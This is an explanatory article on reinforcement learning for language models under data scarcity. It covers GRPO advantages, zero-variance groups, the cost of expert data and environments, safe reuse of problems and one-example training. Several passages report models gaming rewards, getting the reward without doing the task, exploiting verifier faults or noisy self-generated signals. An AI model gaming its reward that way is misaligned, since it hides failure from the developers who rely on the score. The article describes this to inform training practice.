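# Reinforcement learning for language models when training data is scarce

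## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what data it uses

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after two earlier stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning used to be a small final step. Since late 2024, developers have devoted a growing share of their effort to it because it produces "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer and are much better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors.

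Reinforcement learning needs problems of the right difficulty, a reliable way to score answers and a great many attempts, and any of these can be scarce. Competition problems with published answers are finite, and specialists who could write new ones are expensive. For many kinds of question, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Generating the attempts takes computing time. Researchers have proposed many ways to cope, most of which replace a checked answer with something less certain, so the recurring worry is whether the reward still measures what the designers wanted.

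### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and so, token by token, to every possible response. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, written π(y | x), which gives the probability of response y to problem x. A rollout is one complete response that the policy generates during training. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of problems from a stored collection.
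2. The policy generates a group of rollouts for each problem. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the rollouts differ, and some may reach the right answer while others miss it.
3. A verifier scores every rollout. The verifier may be an answer matcher, which compares the final answer with a stored reference answer, or a suite of tests for computer code, or another model acting as judge.
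4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The next step starts from the adjusted policy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The reward is 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the model's reasoning.

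The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such run in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without supervised fine-tuning. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the 10,400 training steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

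### The objective and the advantage

Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to problem x, and E is the average over problems and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, and β sets its strength.

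Nobody can compute that average exactly, because the number of possible responses is astronomical, so the program estimates it from the sampled rollouts. Raw rewards make a poor guide for the update. A correct answer carries little information if the policy nearly always solves the problem, and a lot if it nearly always fails. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, the reward one would have expected anyway, and call the difference the advantage. In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard algorithm, a second neural network called the critic learns to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic and uses the average reward of the group. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts on the same problem, the advantage is

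A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive advantages together are as large as the six negative ones, so the update shifts probability from the wrong answers towards the right ones. These figures use the population formula for the standard deviation. The sample formula, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and the diversity of rewards among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is.

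Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, and the update raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to that advantage. When one batch of rollouts is used for several updates, GRPO limits the change through clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves than subtracting the mean alone would. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, whereas if four are correct, each gets +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the single correct rollout gets 0.875. Lambert points out a drawback of this change, which is that the policy may learn the most from a problem it solves only once in many tries. This matters when there are few problems to train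 on.

GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less memory and compute. The critic is typically as large as the policy, so removing it roughly halves both during training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). It is not clear that GRPO learns better. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but came close once the researchers had tuned it. GRPO also needs several attempts at each problem to compute a group average. DeepSeek used 64 per problem in *DeepSeekMath*.

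### How supervised training differs

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict every token of a worked solution. *DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in one framework, in which both change the probabilities of tokens in some text. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from a dataset that people selected and gives every token a weight of 1. GRPO uses text generated by the current policy and gives each token a weight that depends on the advantage, which can be negative.

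In supervised training, a worked solution of 500 tokens gives the model 500 tokens to predict. In reinforcement learning, a rollout of the same length receives a single reward, which doesn't show which line went wrong. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes that the model learns nothing from this reward when every rollout in the group receives the same one. Supervised training therefore provides far more information per response, but a person or a stronger model has to write the solutions. Reinforcement learning can work with only the final answer, because the model generates the text it learns from. It also lets the model find its own way to the answer, whereas supervised training ties it to what *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) calls a single gold path. DeepSeek's researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit the model.

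R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to supervised data, beginning with several thousand examples of readable reasoning built from R1-Zero's output. Human annotators converted some of the text into a more natural style and checked what a model had rewritten. Demonstrations were still useful, even in much smaller numbers.

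### Human preferences and checkable answers

Developers use reinforcement learning on language models in two main set-ups, which ask different things of people.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. People first write demonstrations for a round of supervised fine-tuning. They then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that fits these choices. Researchers usually assume that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, so people would prefer a response that scores one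 point higher about 73% of the time. The trained reward model can score any number of new rollouts without further human work. Its scores predict what people would prefer, and they reflect the gaps and disagreements in the comparisons.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), people supply problems with either a reference answer or tests that a piece of code must pass. They don't need to collect comparisons or train a reward model. The name comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024. The table compares its data with that of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the RLHF recipe, and DeepSeek-R1, which used both RLHF and RLVR.

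| Model | Demonstrations | Preference data | Prompts for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 10,000 | comparisons on 33,000 prompts | 31,000, scored by a reward model |
| Tülu 3 | about 1 million, mostly synthetic | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 with automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | several thousand at first, later about 800,000 | 66,000 pairs for helpfulness | about 80,000 with automatic checks, plus 66,000 general ones |

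The sets of checkable problems are small compared with the roughly one million examples that Tülu 3 used in each of its other stages. One reason is that a model can train on the same problem repeatedly, producing new rollouts each time. Another is that checkable problems are harder to find than they seem. DeepSeek's 80,000 consist of 26,000 mathematics, 17,000 coding, 22,000 science and 15,000 logic problems, and the science questions are all multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark. The company left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check. The original tests for several thousand problems from programming competition websites were not public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The researchers discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest they chose those that caught known incorrect solutions. A verifier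 built this way can still reject a correct program or accept an incorrect one.

The term "human feedback" is also now used loosely. The 66,000 preference pairs in the table came from DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, rather than from people. The model judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled.

### Drift and exploration

The penalty in the objective measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows large when the policy favours text that the reference model would hardly ever write. In RLHF the penalty guards against an imperfect reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without giving better answers.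 An automatic check leaves less to exploit, so developers have weakened the penalty. DeepSeek set β at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, where a learned reward model did the scoring. For R1-Zero it set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert lists several later reasoning models whose developers removed the penalty altogether to let the policy explore further. Removing it relies on the reward being sound. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps the penalty to steady training when verifiable data is limited, and a method that replaces reference answers with a less reliable signal has, if anything, more reason to keep it.

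Exploration matters because the policy can learn only from responses it produces. If none of its rollouts contains the key step of a proof or the right algorithm, the verifier has nothing to reward. The simplest way to control exploration is the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less common. Rollouts are nearly identical if the temperature is too low and incoherent if it is too high. DeepSeek used 1.0 for most of its training and cut it to 0.7 in the last stage to avoid incoherence. Clipping also affects exploration. With a limit of 20%, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but it can raise a token at 0.9 all the way to 1. The limit therefore mostly restricts rare but promising choices, and several developers have relaxed it for increases in probability. DeepSeek set the limit for R1's first stage at 10, which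 allows an elevenfold rise, and reported that lower values cut off learning from many tokens and degraded the model, while higher ones risked instability.

### External and internal scarcity

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes external from internal data scarcity. External scarcity is a lack of costly supervision from outside the model, which includes detailed human feedback, preference data, expert annotations, step-by-step demonstrations and problems paired with reference answers. Internal scarcity is a lack of experience that the model generates for itself, and it covers limits on the number and length of rollouts and on the exploration budget. The field is young, with 8 of the surveyed papers dating from 2024 and 109 from 2025.

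R1-Zero's training suggests that a cap on rollout length can hold a model back even when problems are plentiful. For the first 8,200 steps, DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the cap, and response length and performance both jumped immediately. The researchers attribute the jump to the higher cap.

Reducing the need for human labels often increases the need for computing. RLVR requires fewer human labels, but *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) points out the computing time needed for repeated rollouts over the whole dataset. A developer with problems but no reference answers can have the policy attempt each problem many times and treat the most common answer as correct, which also takes computing time in place of human work. The reward then measures agreement with the most common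 answer, which may be wrong. Yu and colleagues call the reliability of such internal rewards an open problem because the signals are often noisy, and a policy may learn to exploit them or lose abilities it had before.

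## Why a shortage of data weakens the learning signal

Textbooks, forums and exam papers contain far more questions than a training run could use. But many of them have no reliable way to check an answer, and GRPO can learn only from questions that the current policy solves on some attempts and fails on others.

### Problems with checked answers

Public mathematics problems are plentiful. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, counted 1,673,514 items in sixteen open collections for RLVR, or 1,197,691 different problem texts after removing repeats across collections. Even that number overstates the variety, because most collections contain the same material in filtered, reworded or recombined form. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million public items to where they were first collected or written, and 20 original sources accounted for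 more than 99.7% of them. For the openly documented model Olmo 3, the developers combined at least six community collections of mathematics problems (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Xin's sixteen collections include three of those six, as well as the combined set.

Programming problems with tests are scarcer than mathematics problems. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists 25,433 training problems in TACO, a well-known collection. It lists 27,000 coding problems and about 450,000 mathematics problems in another collection, Eurus-2-RL. Writing the tests is the difficult part. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) mention a project that generated 1,656,000 coding questions but obtained tests for only 380,000 of them. They describe checkable science problems as much scarcer than mathematics or code problems, and they knew of no open RLVR data for cybersecurity. One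 public collection holds 650,000 questions and answers from university textbooks, but many of the answers are specialised formulas or explanations several paragraphs long, which a simple program cannot mark.

A developer who wants to train a small model on competition mathematics has plenty of material. Data is scarce for stronger models, which have already mastered most of that material, and for subjects where nobody has written an automatic check for answers.

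### Expert work and environments for agents

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers pay people to define what a good answer is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project at the data company Mercor in which several hundred contractors wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Each task took several hours. One contractor found the company through an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task would pay the contractor about $135 and cost the client roughly $200. Lawyers and doctors presumably cost more. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models.

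Preference comparisons take less effort per item, but public spending figures rarely separate them from other expert work. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that this estimate covers a broad category of services.

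Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, need environments as well as questions. A typical environment is a copy of a holiday-rental website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a program checks the result. In a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report prices they gathered from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices in China for recordings of people at work, which developers buy to train agents.

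| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of one user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440 | 虎嗅网 |
| Record of a complete piece of work (China) | about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500 | 虎嗅网 |

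Money does not seem to be the main obstacle for the largest laboratories. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which is still small next to what such companies spend on computing. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained more about quality. Models find ways to get the reward without doing the task, and builders need many rounds of correction to close the loopholes. One laboratory researcher described many of the environments on sale as buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers have blacklisted suppliers whose data they found in disarray. The same article reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a respected set of software tasks, after an audit of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%.

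Technical work also limits supply. *DockSmith* (2026) identifies building reliable software containers, in which a model can run and test its code, as a major bottleneck in training software agents. Existing benchmarks usually contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes as enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

### How a group of rollouts loses its signal

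Suppose the policy has pass rate p on a problem, and the training program samples G independent rollouts. All of them are correct with probability p^G, and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. In both cases every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL penalty, if the developer uses one. The probability of such a zero-variance group is

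p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with a published record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight rollouts, 44% of the problems would give no signal. The share falls to 32% with 16 rollouts and to 17% with 64, which take eight times the computing of the original groups. The formula assumes that rollouts are independent, but this barely changes the estimate. When Bay and Yearick instead drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, 43% had no variance.

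They treat the last 11.2% of problems as giving no learning signal at any group size, because the model solved them either 0 or 64 times in 64 attempts. This is a little too strong, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts. Some of these problems would therefore produce a signal with more samples.

Logs from actual training runs show losses of a similar size. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports on the first 200 training steps for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 base model, with 256 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 61% of groups were entirely wrong, 5% were entirely correct, and 34% were mixed. For the larger models, 44% to 49% of groups were mixed, and more of the wasted groups were entirely correct because these models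 had already mastered more of the problems.

### A pool of 1,000 problems

Suppose that, in a pool of 1,000 problems, the policy solves 400 problems 95% of the time, 200 half the time and 400 only 1% of the time. In one pass, it generates eight rollouts for each problem.

- The 400 easy problems yield 400 × 0.337, or about 135 useful groups.
- The 200 medium problems yield 200 × 0.992, or about 198.
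- The 400 hard problems yield 400 × 0.077, or about 31.

About 364 of the 1,000 groups are useful for training. The other 636, which contain about 5,100 of the 8,000 rollouts, provide no learning signal. Medium problems make up a fifth of the pool but supply more than half of the useful groups.

These numbers change as the policy learns. The table follows the same pool through some possible later states.

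| State of the policy | Easy 400 | Medium 200 | Hard 400 | Useful groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 364 |
| Improved, but hard problems still out of reach | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 129 |
| Improved, with some progress on hard problems | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 326 |
| Nearly everything solved | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 181 |

If the policy still can't solve the hard problems, its progress on the others cuts the number of useful groups by almost two-thirds. If it begins to solve the hard ones, they replace most of the lost signal, at least for a while. Skipping the useless groups can save computing time, but it doesn't provide new problems to learn from.

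A problem's usefulness depends on the model as much as on the problem, and this affects what laboratories buy. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so a task that cost $2,000 may be useful only briefly.

### One bit per rollout

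A right-or-wrong reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout was. It carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. For a known pass rate p the amount is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which gives 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.29 at 0.95 and about 0.08 at 0.01. The 8,000 rollouts in the example pool carry about 2,800 bits between them at the start, or roughly a third of a bit each. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the right-or-wrong verdicts on all 5.3 million rollouts come to at most two-thirds of a megabyte. A policy can improve a great deal on so little, presumably because pretraining has already given it most of what it needs and the reward only has to select among things it can do. Human preference labels are no richer, since a choice between two responses is also worth one bit at most.

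Hard problems need many rollouts because the policy rarely solves them. A policy needs 1/p rollouts on average to produce one success, which is 100 rollouts at a pass rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. For a 95% chance of at least one success, it needs about 300 and 3,000 rollouts respectively. Sampling larger groups reduces the noise in the comparison but doesn't reduce the average number of rollouts needed per success. Bay and Yearick calculated that a group's average update reaches 95% of the size an unlimited group would give with 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, estimate that a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% may need 10,000 or more rollouts for a stable update, and 10,000 rollouts would produce about ten correct answers.

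Few developers can afford this, so the policy usually learns from hard problems through isolated successes. In the example pool, about 97% of the useful groups from hard problems contain exactly one correct rollout, which has an advantage of +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each wrong one. On an easy problem with one failure in eight, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has +0.38. In both cases, one response largely determines what the policy learns from the problem, and the policy also learns from features of that response that had no bearing on the answer. The effects of these features tend to average out in a large and varied batch. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Variance* that they do not average out with very few problems, and that the direction of the update depends on which rare successes and failures happen to be sampled.

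### When the problems become too easy

Researchers call a problem saturated when the policy solves it in nearly every rollout. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can still learn from such problems. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested each copy on five mathematics benchmarks.

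| Problems used for training | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 40.6% |
| The whole MATH training set | 7,500 | 40.9% |
| MATH problems solved 121 to 127 times in 128 | 2,147 | 40.7% |
| MATH problems solved 120 times or fewer | 2,898 | 41.7% |
| Problems from a harder set, solved about half the time | 2,147 | 44.0% |

With the same number of problems, training on medium-difficulty problems gave a gain of 3.4 points, compared with 0.1 for the saturated set. Training on the whole training set worked less well than training on only its unsaturated part. The medium-difficulty problems came from a different collection, so their content may explain some of the advantage, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction.

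Lu and colleagues saw the same thing at a larger scale. After more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on 136,000 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers in 16 rollouts on only about 25% of them. A more capable model used up the data sooner. The training recipe had kept improving the 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps, but a 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving, or got worse, after about 300. Training the larger model further on the old problems lowered its average score by 0.79 points, whereas training it on those problems plus newly generated tasks raised the score by 2.27 points.

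The share of groups that provide no learning signal can also grow within a single run. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged 16,882 steps of GRPO training on MATH with groups of eight. The share of zero-variance groups rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run, and these groups used more than 46 million tokens in total.

Problems that a model appears to have mastered keep a little signal as long as the policy still fails on them occasionally, but ordinary sampling rarely finds it. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained each of two models only on MATH problems that the model had solved eight times out of eight. The average score over eight benchmarks rose slightly for the smaller model, from 28.15 to 28.93, and more clearly for the larger one, from 35.76 to 38.74. This is probably because eight successes don't prove mastery. A problem with a pass rate of 95%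 passes this filter 66% of the time, and when the policy meets it again, a third of the new groups will contain a failure. A stricter filter removes the effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 190 MATH problems on which a model was either right in all of 512 rollouts or wrong in all of them. Training on these produced no advantage signal, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

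Verifier errors matter more as this point approaches. Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly 99% of the time and the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. About half of the rollouts marked wrong are actually right, and GRPO pushes the policy away from them as hard as from real mistakes. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, describes this effect and traces most training plateaus to three causes: problems that were too easy, problems that were practically impossible within the rollout budget, and faults in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. These causes can look alike on a graph of average reward, which is a reason to record the shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. When the reward stays at zero, *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook by Verma (2026), recommends checking the variance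 within groups and the code that extracts the answer.

### Narrow coverage

A set of problems at the right difficulty can still be too narrow. The policy receives rewards only on the training problems, so training doesn't encourage skills that those problems don't require. Chen and colleagues trained a very small model on 4,700 problems in combinatorics and probability, using both worked solutions and reinforcement learning. Accuracy on unseen problems of the same kind from the same source rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. On a set of generated reasoning puzzles, it went from 6.0% to 6.8%, which is within the margin of error.

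Gains in one area can also come with losses in another. When Yang and colleagues trained their larger model on mathematics it had already mastered, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 19.6% to 32.0%, while its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 38.9% to 31.3%. Similarly, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics problems are easy to produce, but that what a model learns from them transfers less well to other abilities.

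Lu and colleagues generated new tasks in mathematics, programming and science, and training on them also improved performance on logic puzzles, which shows that some transfer occurs. But the largest gains came where the original data was scarcest. Another 1,100 GPU-hours of training on the original problems raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's science score by 0.13 points, while the same amount of training with the new tasks included raised it by 3.48 points. Since most public mathematics collections draw on the same 20 sources, adding another such collection is unlikely to have a comparable effect.

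## Training repeatedly on a small set of problems

A developer who has run out of new problems can train on the old ones again. In supervised training this soon backfires, because every pass shows the model the same text and pushes it towards memorising the wording. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage in pretraining. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the same text. They then compared each model's loss, its error in predicting unseen text, with the loss they would have expected from the same amount of fresh text. The gap grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats, and it was wider for larger models and smaller datasets. In the simplest version of their formula, the penalty is

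P · R · N / U

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and P a fitted constant. With 500 million different tokens and a fixed computing budget, their most detailed formula recommended three passes with a model of 2.2 billion parameters. That model predicted text better than a model of 700 million parameters after ten passes, which was the recommendation of an older formula that ignores overfitting.

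When reinforcement learning revisits a problem, only the problem and its reference answer stay the same. The policy generates new rollouts at every visit, so the text it learns from changes as it improves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that the policy's pass rate on the problem changes too. A problem that produced one success in eight rollouts on the first visit may produce five in eight on the tenth, and the update then corrects different mistakes. Once the policy solves the problem every time, it has no further effect on training, whereas supervised training keeps raising the probability of the stored text until the model can reproduce it from memory.

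Repetition is still risky because the verifier checks only the final answer. A policy trained on the same problem enough times can learn to produce that answer using a method that works for no other problem.

### How many repeats are safe

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues tested how many times training problems can be reused before performance suffers. They used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on a collection of more than 50,000 mathematics problems. To vary reuse while keeping the total amount of training data fixed, they drew a random subset of the collection for each run and cycled through it until they reached the total. With a total of 50,000 visits, for example, a reuse factor of 25 means visiting 2,000 problems 25 times each, and a factor of 100 means visiting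 500 problems 100 times each. On 500 unseen problems from the same collection, the models did about as well with a reuse factor of 25 as with no reuse, but they clearly overfit at a factor of 100.

The safe limit in this set-up is therefore somewhere between 25 and 100 repeats. A higher reuse factor also meant fewer different problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a smaller problem set. Every subset kept the full collection's mix of difficulties, which a developer with only a few problems may not have.

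The mix of easy and hard problems in a small training set can matter a great deal. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on sets of 100, 200 or 500 generated problems. Some sets contained only easy problems, and others mixed easy, medium and hard ones. On counting problems, training on 100 mixed problems raised test accuracy from 31.3% to 44.2%, as much as training on 500 easy ones did. Training on 100 easy problems lowered it to 21.9%. That run went well for 150 steps, but then its updates spiked to more than 850 times their usual size and its reward fell. Training on 200 easy problems remained stable.

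Bauer and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the collapse may have been bad luck. On problems about positions on a grid, training on 100 easy examples raised accuracy from 26.1% to 49.9%, and training on 100 mixed ones raised it to 56.6%. Larger sets didn't always help. All the counting runs had 300 steps, so the model saw each problem in a larger set fewer times. The model trained on 500 mixed counting problems reached only 35.5%, but its score on validation problems was still rising when training stopped.

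### A scaling law for limited data

Tan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts how much a model gains from more data. Let L be the share of unseen problems that the model gets wrong, D the amount of training data and N the number of parameters. Then

log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) measures how fast the model learns. Larger models learn faster, but k(N) flattens out towards the limit K_max. For the base models (those straight from pretraining), one fit gives K_max = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion. Doubling the data then cuts the error rate by about 3% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 7% for a 32-billion one and 9% for a 72-billion one. However large the model, the cut can never exceed about 11%.

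The researchers fitted these constants to models of up to 32 billion parameters and closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model learned. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but their limit was lower. At that limit, doubling the data removes only about 6% of errors. Evidence for flattening beyond 32 billion parameters is limited because the largest Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion.

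A straight power law also can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that enough data would remove every error. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve instead, in which the error rate levels off at a floor that depends on model size. According to that fit, models with 3 to 72 billion parameters made half of their possible gain after roughly 3,600 to 5,900 problems. If so, most of the 50,000 problems contributed only to the second half of the gain, which may help explain why repeating a smaller set worked almost as well.

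*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026) gives reasons for caution about applying such formulas elsewhere. The researchers trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, fitted formulas to small runs, and checked the predictions on runs with ten and a hundred times as much compute. The predictions held up once they measured performance by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, rather than by average score, which doesn't rise smoothly with training. But in Craftax, the best model size for a given compute budget didn't always grow with the budget. The researchers link this to interference, in which progress on one skill slows progress on another, and they argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. They describe the work of Tan and colleagues as specific to its domain. Both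 games generate new levels on demand, so the study doesn't show how often an agent can reuse old ones.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on a single problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. They picked one problem from a pool of 1,209 because its pass rate had varied a lot in an earlier training run, and filled each batch with 128 copies of it. With eight rollouts per copy, the policy attempted the problem 1,024 times per step, or about two million times in 2,000 steps.

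In this problem, the pressure P of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A and to the cube of the wind speed V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, which gives k = 1/256. The task is to find the wind speed when the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. This gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7 miles per hour. The stored reference answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

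The model could nearly solve the problem before training. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 about 58% of the time and 12.8 about 6% of the time, and the cube root at the end caused most of its difficulty. If the verifier accepted only 12.8, about 41% of the groups would have contained both a success and a failure at the start of training, which is more than enough for learning.

The table gives results on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from MATH, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks including MATH500.

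| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The wind-pressure problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| A geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both of these | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| The whole pool of 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The study's best-known result, a rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, came from training on the geometry problem, and training on the wind-pressure problem gave almost as good a result. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same benchmarks. This somewhat inflates all the trained scores, but it shouldn't favour training on the single problem over training on the pool by much.

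Most problems produced similar gains. Of the 14 that the researchers tried individually, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. A problem with a wrong reference answer raised it by 18 points, and one that was too difficult raised it by 9. The model almost never earned a reward on either of these two. Accuracy rose in every branch of mathematics in MATH500, and training on a problem from one branch didn't reliably improve that branch the most.

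### Gains after mastery, and gibberish

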